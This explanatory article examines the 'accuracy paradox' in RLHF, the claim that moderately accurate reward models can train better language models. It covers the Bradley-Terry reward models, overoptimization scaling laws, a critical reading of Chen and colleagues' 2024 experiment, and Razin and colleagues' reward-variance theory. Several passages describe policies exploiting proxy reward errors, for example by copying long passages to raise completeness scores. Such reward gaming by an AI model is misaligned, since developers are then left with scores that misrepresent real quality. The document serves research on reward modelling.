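# The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF: when more accurate reward models train worse language models

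## How RLHF uses a reward model, and why accuracy was expected to help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, grades a language model's outputs during training. The accuracy paradox is the finding that a moderately accurate reward model can produce a better language model than the most accurate one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported this in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, based on question-answering experiments. It contradicts the common assumption that a more accurate reward model always helps.

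People can often tell which of two answers is better even when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. RLHF uses these judgements to train language models. Since people cannot judge every output a language model produces in training, engineers train a reward model to imitate human judgements, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and now counts it as one part of a longer process, alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

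### The three steps

The standard example of RLHF is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with loosely related sentences instead of an answer. Ouyang and colleagues collected demonstrations of good answers for about 13,000 training prompts and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The language model in training is usually called the policy, and this fine-tuned model is the starting policy.

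In the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that gives a single number, r. To fit it, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

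P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The loss for one pair is −log P, where P is the predicted chance that the output people preferred would win. The loss is 0.31 if that output leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and teams choose a zero point afterwards.

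In the third step the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a policy-gradient algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. No person labels anything at this stage. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximize, averaged over the training prompts x, as:

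E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected proxy reward, which is the average score of outputs y that the current policy π generates for the prompt. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over outputs from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), and it is zero when the two policies are identical. An output that π generates ten times as often as π₀ contributes a log ratio of 2.3 to that average. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

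Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to the texts the reward model was trained on. The penalty's effect varies a lot. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set λ to 0.001 while KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Lambert nonetheless describes it as the most popular restraint as of 2026.

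That objective does not include the ground truth reward, the quality people actually want. Training raises the ground truth reward only to the extent that it rises with the proxy reward.

Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. The policy writes N outputs, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 5.9 for N = 1,000. Because the method needs no training and its KL divergence is easy to calculate, it is a convenient way to study how far one can optimize against a reward model.

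### Two kinds of accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test items that a reward model judges correctly, but the items come in two kinds.

Some reward models label single texts. Suppose a test set has ten sentences, three of them with factual errors. The reward model flags two of the three and also flags one sound sentence. It is right on eight of ten, so its accuracy is 80%. (A model that passed every sentence would get 70% and catch no errors, so the figure means little without the mix of labels.)

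Other reward models rank pairs. Here a test item is two outputs for the same prompt, and the reward model is right if the better one gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Four outputs make six pairs, as in this invented example:

| Output | Ground truth reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | −2.98 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.0 | −2.99 | 1.0 |
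| D | 0.1 | −3.0 | −3.00 | −3.0 |
| Ranking accuracy | | 6/6 = 100% | 6/6 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% |

Model 3 ranks B and C in the wrong order, so it gets one pair wrong. Models 1 and 2 rank every pair correctly, although Model 2 gives B, C and D almost the same score. Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each difference in score. A policy that almost never writes A would therefore get very little guidance from Model 2, despite its perfect accuracy. Razin and colleagues built a theory of this gap between accuracy and usefulness for training. It uses reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the outputs a policy is likely to produce.

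Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) report both kinds of accuracy in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, the source of the dataset that Chen and colleagues later used. One of their reward models labels parts of sentences as relevant or not, with 69.6% accuracy. A second labels whole sentences for factual errors, with 77.8% accuracy. A third ranks pairs of answers by completeness, with 70.9% accuracy. Accuracy on labels and accuracy on pairs measure different things, even when the percentages are similar.

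People disagree with each other, which limits how accurate any reward model can be, so reward model accuracies may look low. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers represented in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers left out of it with 69.6%. Accuracy also rises slowly with more data or larger models. In the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the training data added about 1.1% to ranking accuracy, and doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8%.

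A reward model's accuracy also varies with the texts it ranks. Bai and colleagues found that ranking accuracy fell when both outputs in a pair already had high scores, which is a problem because training produces high-scoring outputs. Razin and colleagues point out the related problem that public tests are often off-policy, meaning that their outputs don't come from the policy being trained.

### Why researchers simulate the ground truth

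Checking whether a reward model has trained a good policy requires measuring the ground truth reward. The obvious way is to ask people, but that is expensive, particularly when the differences are small and the experiment needs measurements at many points in many training runs.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy against a proxy, and could use the gold model to score any output at any point at almost no cost.

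Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is larger than the proxies to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. They repeated the set-up with openly available models and also tried flipping 25% of the labels, since human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

The drawback is that the "truth" in such experiments is also a fallible model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want, and that reward models may share mistakes. In one of their examples, the gold model scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and gave a rambling answer about potholes a higher score (0.55) than "A sponge" (0.48).

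### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is training so hard on the proxy reward that the ground truth reward levels off or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it learned. An overoptimized policy does get better at its task of earning high scores from the reward model, but that task differs slightly from the intended one.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human judges. They trained summarization policies with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse while their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

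With a simulated ground truth, Gao and colleagues could trace the whole curve. The gold score rose, peaked and declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. They wrote d for the square root of KL divergence and fitted one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Bai and colleagues had earlier given a simple reason for using the square root of KL divergence. For a small change in the policy, reward rises in proportion to the change while KL divergence rises with the square of the change, so reward should grow linearly with d.

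In both formulas, α controls the early rise in the gold score and β controls the later decline. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at α²/4β, when d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, then falls back to zero at d = 5. Halving β doubles the peak score to 2.5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). A smaller β again makes the peak later, and also higher in the usual case where α exceeds β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula breaks down close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

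As Gao and colleagues made the proxy reward model larger, β fell smoothly, while α in the reinforcement-learning formula hardly changed. Larger reward models therefore gave higher peak gold scores. They attribute β mainly to the reward model's errors on outputs unlike its training data, and interpret its decline as growing robustness. More data also helped once the reward model had more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, it did little better than chance. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it was no substitute for a better reward model.

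Bai and colleagues had also found larger reward models more robust. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their human data and used one to check the other. Later work has mostly added detail to these findings. According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the same decline appears in direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

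The role of data is clearer since Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who proved a limit on the gain in ground truth reward under simplified assumptions:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of ground truth reward across possible outputs, and p the fraction of them that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve beats the average by an amount that grows very slowly with the number of draws. More data therefore keeps helping, but at a steeply falling rate. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by roughly 40%, provided K grows too. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this shape accounted for 97–99% of the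 variation.

All this made it reasonable to expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. Increasing a reward model's size and training data raises both its accuracy and the peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues made a more direct comparison by using best-of-N sampling to optimize summaries for ROUGE, a crude measure of word overlap with a reference text. ROUGE agreed with labellers only about 57% of the time, even on summaries from their supervised models. Summary quality peaked sooner and much lower when they optimized for ROUGE than when they optimized for their learned reward models.

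This argument has a gap, because Gao and colleagues measured reward-model quality by validation loss, the average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs, rather than by accuracy. They varied the reward models' size and training data, and guessed that two models with the same validation loss would be equally robust regardless of either. They found weak evidence for this. Unlike ranking accuracy, validation loss depends on how far apart the scores are. In the table above, Models 1 and 2 are both perfectly accurate, but Model 2's average loss is about five times as high.

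## The 2024 experiment and what it can show

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of reward model accuracy by training the same language models against reward models that differed in accuracy, then scoring the results. They took the dataset, the kinds of reward model and the training settings from Wu and colleagues, whose earlier work therefore explains much of what the 2024 experiment measured.

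### Three reward models for one task

The dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for validation and 948 for testing. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. Many questions are ambiguous, and a good answer covers more than one reading. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two answers, because Robert Borden retired that year and Arthur Meighen succeeded him.

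Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 of the training questions and had it answer the remaining training questions and the validation questions. Paid annotators then marked three kinds of error in its answers. For each kind, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model from Longformer, a language model that can read long texts.

The relevance model flags any sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas, semicolons or full stops) that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The factuality model compares each sentence with the passages. It should flag T5-large's claim that Meighen was prime minister "from 1920 to 1926", since he lost office in 1921 and returned only for a few months in 1926.

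The completeness model was trained on pairs of answers that Wu and colleagues ranked automatically. They ranked each answer by how closely the passage sentences it drew on matched those behind a corrected answer written by annotators. Chen and colleagues report "binary classification accuracy" for all three reward models, but the completeness figure is ranking accuracy.

To get reward models of different accuracy, Chen and colleagues trained them for different lengths of time:

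| Reward model | What it judges | Training steps | Accuracy | Accuracy without any skill | Accuracy of the evaluating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | sub-sentences | 2–2,852 | 0.49–0.69 | 0.52 | 0.696 |
| Factuality | sentences | 2–1,256 | 0.64–0.77 | 0.68 | 0.778 |
| Completeness | pairs of answers | 30–5,730 | 0.44–0.70 | 0.50 | 0.709 |

"Without any skill" means answering "no error" every time for the first two, and guessing for the third. The first two figures follow from the label counts Wu and colleagues give for their training data.

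### The runs and the result

The policies were T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, with about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues trained them with PPO for 80,000 episodes of one generated answer each. The relevance reward was +0.3 for each good sub-sentence and -0.3 for each bad one. The factuality reward was +0.5 for each good sentence and -0.5 for each bad one, and the completeness reward was a single rescaled score per answer. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.3, and a run stopped if KL divergence passed 20. Chen and colleagues then scored the trained policies with three other reward models, which they describe as independent.

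Chen and colleagues report that the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model in all three tasks and at all three model sizes. They don't define "moderate" or give the accuracy at which the score peaked in any task, the peak score, or the score under the most accurate reward model. The results appear only as nine coloured surfaces, which plot the policy's score against the reward model's accuracy and number of training steps. For T5-small, the scores run from roughly 0.4 to 0.7 for relevance and from 0.75 to 1.0 for factuality. Both scores are the share of the text that the evaluating model classifies as error-free.

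The surfaces look more informative than they are. A reward model saved after a given number of steps has only one accuracy. If each task's reward models came from a single training run, the data points lie along one line across the floor of the plot, and the plotting software filled in the rest of the surface. Chen and colleagues don't state how many policies they trained, so readers can't tell how many points support each peak.

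It is also unclear what a high score means for the answer as a whole. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large on all three rewards at once, because the rewards compete: relevance favours short answers and completeness long ones. On the validation questions, that policy scored 0.516 for relevance, 0.825 for factuality and 0.266 for completeness. The T5-small policies of Chen and colleagues reached about 0.7, nearly 1.0 and at least 0.8. If the scales match, a much smaller model did far better on every measure, which would be odd unless each policy trained on one reward alone. (Chen and colleagues don't specify this.)

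When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, completeness jumped to 0.742, but the policy was copying long stretches of the passages. Its answers were 76% longer and its relevance score fell to 0.249. So a policy that scores higher on completeness may well be one that readers would like less.

### Do the explanations fit the plots?

Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models give rewards better suited to the task, make training more stable and reduce overfitting. To support the first two ideas, they compared two runs for each task: the one with the best-performing reward model and the one with the most accurate. This is how the best-performing one differed for T5-small:

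| Task | Average reward | Variance of reward | Average KL divergence | Variance of KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | higher | higher | lower | lower |
| Factuality | higher | lower | higher | lower |
| Completeness | lower | higher | higher | higher |

No column has the same entry in all three rows, yet Chen and colleagues describe each pattern favourably. They call low KL divergence with low variance "stable alignment" and high KL divergence with high variance "a flexible approach". These explanations fit opposite results equally well, so they don't explain much. Chen and colleagues also contradict themselves on factuality. In the results section, they report less variable rewards from the best-performing model, but in the analysis a paragraph later they describe "higher and more varied rewards" for both relevance and factuality, and say the variety helps the policy explore.

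The reward comparison would be hard to interpret even if the pattern were consistent. A lenient reward model gives a higher average than a strict one for the same answers. The variance in these plots also seems to be the variance of the average reward over the course of training. If an answer has three sentences, each with an independent 80% chance of earning 0.5 and otherwise losing 0.5, its reward has a variance of 0.48. The plotted variances for factuality with T5-small are below 0.1, as one would expect from averages over many answers. A policy whose reward climbs steadily will have a high variance on this measure because it improved. The reward variance in Razin and colleagues' theory is instead the spread of scores at one moment, so the plots can't confirm or refute that theory.

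The evidence on stability also has a measurement problem. Several KL plots for the larger models fall well below zero, and the axis for T5-base on factuality reaches −8. True KL divergence is never negative, though an estimate from samples can be. The negative values may arise because the policies sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens, at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution further. The sampled answers then don't follow the distribution that the formula assumes. Some of the "variance of KL divergence" may therefore be error in the estimate.

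A reward model that has overfitted its training data should do worse on held-out texts, but the most accurate reward models are by definition the ones that did best on those texts. Chen and colleagues could mean that the policy overfits, but they don't report a comparison between training questions and new ones. A more plausible version of the overfitting explanation is that a reward model might keep improving on the answers in QA-FEEDBACK while getting worse on the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces later in training, which could lead to overoptimization. Measuring the reward models' accuracy on the policies' own answers would test this, but Chen and colleagues leave generalization to unfamiliar texts for future work.

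### What else could produce a peak

The evaluating models are a weak substitute for the ground truth. Their accuracies and F1 scores (a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms) exactly match those Wu and colleagues report for their own reward models. Chen and colleagues almost certainly used those models, which can be downloaded through allenai's *Fine-Grained RLHF*, the code repository for that work. The evaluating models are "independent" only in a limited sense, because they have the same architecture as the reward models used for training and were trained on the same annotated answers. They are also only about one percentage point more accurate than the best of those reward models in each task.

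This should work against the paradox, because a policy trained against a near-copy of its judge ought to score well with that judge, whatever a human reader would think. It also makes overoptimization a poor explanation for a drop in scores with the most accurate reward models, since the policy has little difference between proxy and judge to exploit. If the drop is real, it seems more likely that training against those models went slowly, or that those runs went badly for some unrelated reason. This argument isn't conclusive, because two factuality models with accuracies of 77% and 77.8% could in principle disagree on 45% of sentences if they never made the same mistake. Models trained alike on the same data should disagree far less, though.

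Wu and colleagues found that these judges ranked four trained systems in much the same order as human raters did. But all four were T5-large models, whose answers the judges had learned from. Wu and colleagues declined to score ChatGPT's answers with the judges because they might not generalize. Chen and colleagues applied the judges to T5-small and T5-base without human raters, which could distort the results in either direction.

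Random variation is a more serious problem because it biases the experiment towards the published result. PPO runs differ by chance, so without repeated runs, which point on a noisy surface is highest depends partly on luck. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, 42. Wu and colleagues averaged three runs for each result on the same task, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a later study of imperfect rewards, reports the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

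Suppose each task had ten reward models that were all equally good for training, so that only chance separated the runs. The most accurate one would produce the best run one time in ten. The best run would beat the average run by about 1.5 standard deviations, which could look like a solid advantage. The probability that all nine surfaces peak at a less accurate reward model would be 0.9⁹, or 39%.

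Agreement across nine surfaces is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It would be much stronger if the peaks fell at the same accuracy each time, which the paper doesn't establish. Even then, accuracy might not be the cause. If the same reward models trained all three sizes of policy, a reward model that happened to be unusually good for reasons unrelated to its accuracy would produce the best policy at all three sizes.

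The measured accuracies are also uncertain. If the 500 validation answers resemble the training answers, they contain about 880 sentences with factuality labels, which gives a standard error of around 1.4 percentage points near the top of the accuracy range. A reward model at 0.77 may be no better than one at 0.75. This uncertainty blurs the relationship between reward model accuracy and language model performance rather than creating a peak, but it makes it less certain which reward model is the most accurate.

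### Training time changes more than accuracy

A reward model trained for 30 steps differs from one trained for 5,000 in many ways besides accuracy. This is clearest for completeness, where the size of the scores matters. An untrained model gives all answers similar scores, and the scores usually spread out as training goes on. Engineers correct for this by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. In its instructions, allenai tells users to reset both numbers for each new reward model, but Chen and colleagues list only one pair, a mean of −0.4468 and a standard deviation of 8.3012.

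If they used that pair throughout, two answers scored 8.3 points apart would differ by 0.3 in reward, but by only 0.03 if an early reward model scored them 0.83 points apart. The KL penalty was the same in both cases, so the early model would have pulled the policy away from its starting point much less strongly. Chen and colleagues also rescaled rewards during PPO, which may have offset part of this difference. Still, a medium-strength pull could work best, which would create a peak at medium accuracy even if accuracy itself had no effect.

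For relevance and factuality, the policy receives only a fixed bonus or penalty, so the spread of the reward model's scores has no effect on the reward. The kind of mistake the reward model makes does change with training. Wu and colleagues examined 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model disagreed with the annotators, and all were borderline cases of background information. Two relevance models with the same accuracy could therefore differ in how much background they allow, and would then train policies that differ in how much they include.

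Leniency is a particular concern for factuality. Of the labelled sentences in the training data, 3,411 had no error and 1,600 had one, so a reward model that passed every sentence would be right 68% of the time. The least accurate factuality model, at 0.64, falls below that, and the most accurate is only nine points above it. A reward model that passes nearly everything gives a reward of 0.5 per sentence, so the policy can get more reward by writing more sentences. Longer answers can also score higher for factuality in this task. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the weight on relevance, answers that were nearly 50% longer scored 0.860 instead of 0.760 because they borrowed more from the passages, though much longer answers did worse. A less accurate but more lenient reward model could therefore raise the factuality score by encouraging longer answers, which would make the paradox more likely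 to appear.

A relevance model with 0.49 accuracy ranks pairs about as well as a coin toss, and a completeness model with 0.44 accuracy does slightly worse. Neither would be expected to train a good policy, so it is no surprise that policy performance rises as reward model accuracy goes from low to moderate. The paradox depends entirely on the fall in performance as accuracy goes from moderate to high.

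The "highly accurate" reward models were not very accurate, at 0.69 for relevance, 0.77 for factuality and 0.70 for completeness. Pairs of annotators agreed much more often, on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, on 92% of sentences for factuality, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. Even if the peaks are real, the experiment can't show what a reward model with 90% accuracy would do.

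Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was limited to one dataset of factual questions with long answers, T5 policies, and reward models of a single size and architecture. They recommend repeating the work on other tasks and with more complex models such as Llama 2.

### Two claims of different strength

The paper's title makes the fairly modest claim that better reward models don't always yield better language models. Its conclusion makes the stronger claim that performance peaks at moderate accuracy. People who cite the paper can easily confuse the two, but they lead to different advice. If accuracy alone doesn't predict results, a developer should also measure other properties of a reward model, and would still accept extra accuracy if it took no extra effort. If results peak at moderate accuracy, the developer should stop training the reward model early.

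One reliable case in which the less accurate of two reward models trains the better policy would establish the weaker claim. The 2024 results suggest such cases, but without repeated runs, no single one is certain. The stronger claim requires evidence across the whole range of reward model accuracy that policy performance reliably falls at the high end. Single runs, unreported peak positions and the confounding effect of training time weaken the evidence for this claim more than for the weaker one.

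A comparison on the same dataset points the other way. Wu and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model on annotators' overall preferences, and it ranked only 57.2% of pairs correctly. The policy trained with it made more errors of all three kinds than the policy trained with the three specialized reward models. Raters preferred the specialized-model policy's answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the conventional-model policy's in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The specialized models also gave feedback on individual sentences, so accuracy may not explain the difference here either.

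To test the stronger claim fairly, researchers would train every reward model equally long and lower accuracy another way, such as by flipping some of the labels. They would also repeat each PPO run with several seeds, define "moderate" beforehand, and have people judge the answers.

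## Theory and controlled tests: how a less accurate reward model can train faster

The 2024 experiment left open why extra accuracy could hurt. Razin and colleagues offer an explanation based on training speed. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a policy tends to write, training is slow even when the model ranks them all correctly. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can improve the policy more in the same number of steps.

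### Reward variance

Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the outputs y that a given policy writes for a prompt x:

Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²]

Here r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn outputs. It depends on both the policy and the reward model, and outputs that the policy never produces don't affect it.

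To see why variance matters, take the simplest kind of policy, a tabular one, which has a separate adjustable number (a logit) for each possible output. Raising an output's logit makes that output more likely. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for the logit of output y is:

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

An output gets a strong push only if the policy produces it often and its score is far from the average. If all the common outputs have nearly the same score, no output gets a strong push, because the common ones score close to the average and the others are rare. The sizes of all the pushes add up to at most the standard deviation of the scores. When the variance of the scores is low, the objective is therefore almost flat around the current policy.

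In this invented example, the accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly and the rough model gets A and B the wrong way round:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Accurate model's score | Rough model's score | Push from accurate model | Push from rough model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.2 | −0.0030 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 | +0.0016 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.0014 | +0.08 |
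| D | almost 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Ranking accuracy | | | 100% | 83% | | |
| Reward variance | | | 0.00004 | 0.08 | | |

C is the output we want. The first push toward C is 0.1 × (1 − 0.986) = 0.0014 with the accurate model and 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 with the rough one, which is about 57 times as strong. The accurate model pushes the policy slightly harder toward B than toward C, because the policy writes B four times as often. The accurate model's scores range from −1 to 1, but nearly all of that range separates D from the other outputs, and this policy never writes D.

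With a KL penalty, more training may not help either. The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales them all to add up to 1. At λ = 0.05, the value Razin and colleagues used in their experiments, the accurate model would raise C's probability from 10% to only 13%, however long training lasted, while the rough model would raise it to nearly 100%.

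One remedy is to normalize the scores within each prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm, does this for each group of outputs it samples. In the example, C's push becomes 0.21 with the accurate model and 0.28 with the rough one, so the gap almost disappears. At first, the true reward rises about 1.6 times as fast with the accurate model as with the rough one, because the accurate model also pushes down A, a common and poor output, and the rough model does not.

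So normalization can remove the paradox when the only problem is compressed scores. If the algorithm samples two outputs per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation of their scores leaves only which one scored higher, so only accuracy on those pairs matters. Real reward models are harder to fix this way, because a model that scores two outputs 0.01 apart may well have their order wrong. Razin and colleagues also warn that when the gradient is tiny, an estimate of it from samples may be mostly noise, which larger rewards would amplify. In their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards didn't change the trends.

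### What the theorems prove

The main theorem sets a minimum training time for any chosen gain in expected reward:

time ≥ c · V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The factor c depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum output length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The limit applies to gains in the ground truth reward as well as the proxy reward. If the variance is one eighth as large, the minimum time doubles.

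Razin and colleagues show that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly. Their proof needs this step because a small initial gradient alone wouldn't rule out fast training. For tabular policies, they prove a stronger lower bound on training time, proportional to V^(−1/2). In the example above, this minimum time is about 43 times as long with the accurate model as with the rough one. Because these are only lower bounds, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

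Their second theorem compares reward models of different accuracy. For any starting tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in ground truth reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training achieves it quickly. Training with the accurate model is slow because it ranks all outputs correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model works faster because it gives a single good output the top score and everything else low scores, even though it ranks those other outputs in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, its ranking accuracy could be as low as 0.2%.

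The full version of this theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so an accurate reward model can also be the one that trains faster. It proves that accuracy doesn't determine training speed, but not that moderate accuracy is best.

A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, even among policies with the same expected ground truth reward. To illustrate with the example above, suppose a weaker policy writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.25, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5. The accurate model's variance rises to about 0.99 and the rough model's to only 0.40, because this policy does need to learn to avoid D. The accurate model now raises the true reward faster.

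All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The first covers language models that generate one token at a time, but the other two require tabular policies, which can't transfer anything they learn from one output to another. The problem is also specific to gradient training. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

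### The Pythia experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on pairs of outputs that ArmoRM had labelled. For each of the five, a different share of the prompts had outputs from the starting policy, and the rest had outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which keeps the ranking of outputs correct for every prompt but nearly erases the differences in score on that half.

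They then normalized each reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. This fixes the total variance, so the reward variance below is in effect the share that comes from differences between outputs for the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, from which the policy can't learn which output to prefer.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
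|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compressed model raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Training on a proxy also beat training on ArmoRM itself for the first couple of epochs, so a less accurate reward model did produce a better policy, although only early in training. The experiment used three runs per reward model.

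The correlations are less secure. Razin and colleagues compared properties of the reward models with the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch, and repeated the analysis in four other set-ups with the smaller Pythia-1B:

| Set-up | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
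| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different fine-tuning data | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |

Each correlation is based on only six reward models, so it has to exceed about 0.81 in size to pass the usual 5% significance test. The 0.834 for reward variance barely passes, and the −0.507 for off-policy accuracy doesn't. In the other set-ups, variance alone predicts the ground truth poorly, though it correlates at 0.66 or more with the gain in proxy reward. This makes sense because variance affects how fast the policy raises its proxy reward, but whether that gain reflects a real improvement depends on accuracy. The combined measure predicts the ground truth better in every set-up, although still weakly in one.

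It is also hard to separate the effects of variance and on-policy accuracy. The five trained reward models for Pythia-2.8B rank in the same order on both. Only the compressed model, which nobody would build in practice, departs from this pattern. Without it, on-policy accuracy could explain the results just as well as variance.

A more realistic test used four public reward models. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but not in ground truth reward. The model that produced the largest gain in ground truth reward varied by policy and wasn't always the most accurate one.

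### Faster training can also go wrong sooner

The less accurate reward models raised the ground truth reward faster at first, but Razin and colleagues found that with longer training on these proxies, it levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit the proxies' errors. The perfectly accurate models also reached a given ground truth reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

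This helps reconcile their results with the earlier work on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence from the starting policy, so their plots don't show how many training steps it took to reach a given divergence. A less accurate reward model can produce a higher gold score than a more accurate one after a fixed number of steps but a lower score at a fixed KL divergence, so which model is better depends on when training stops.

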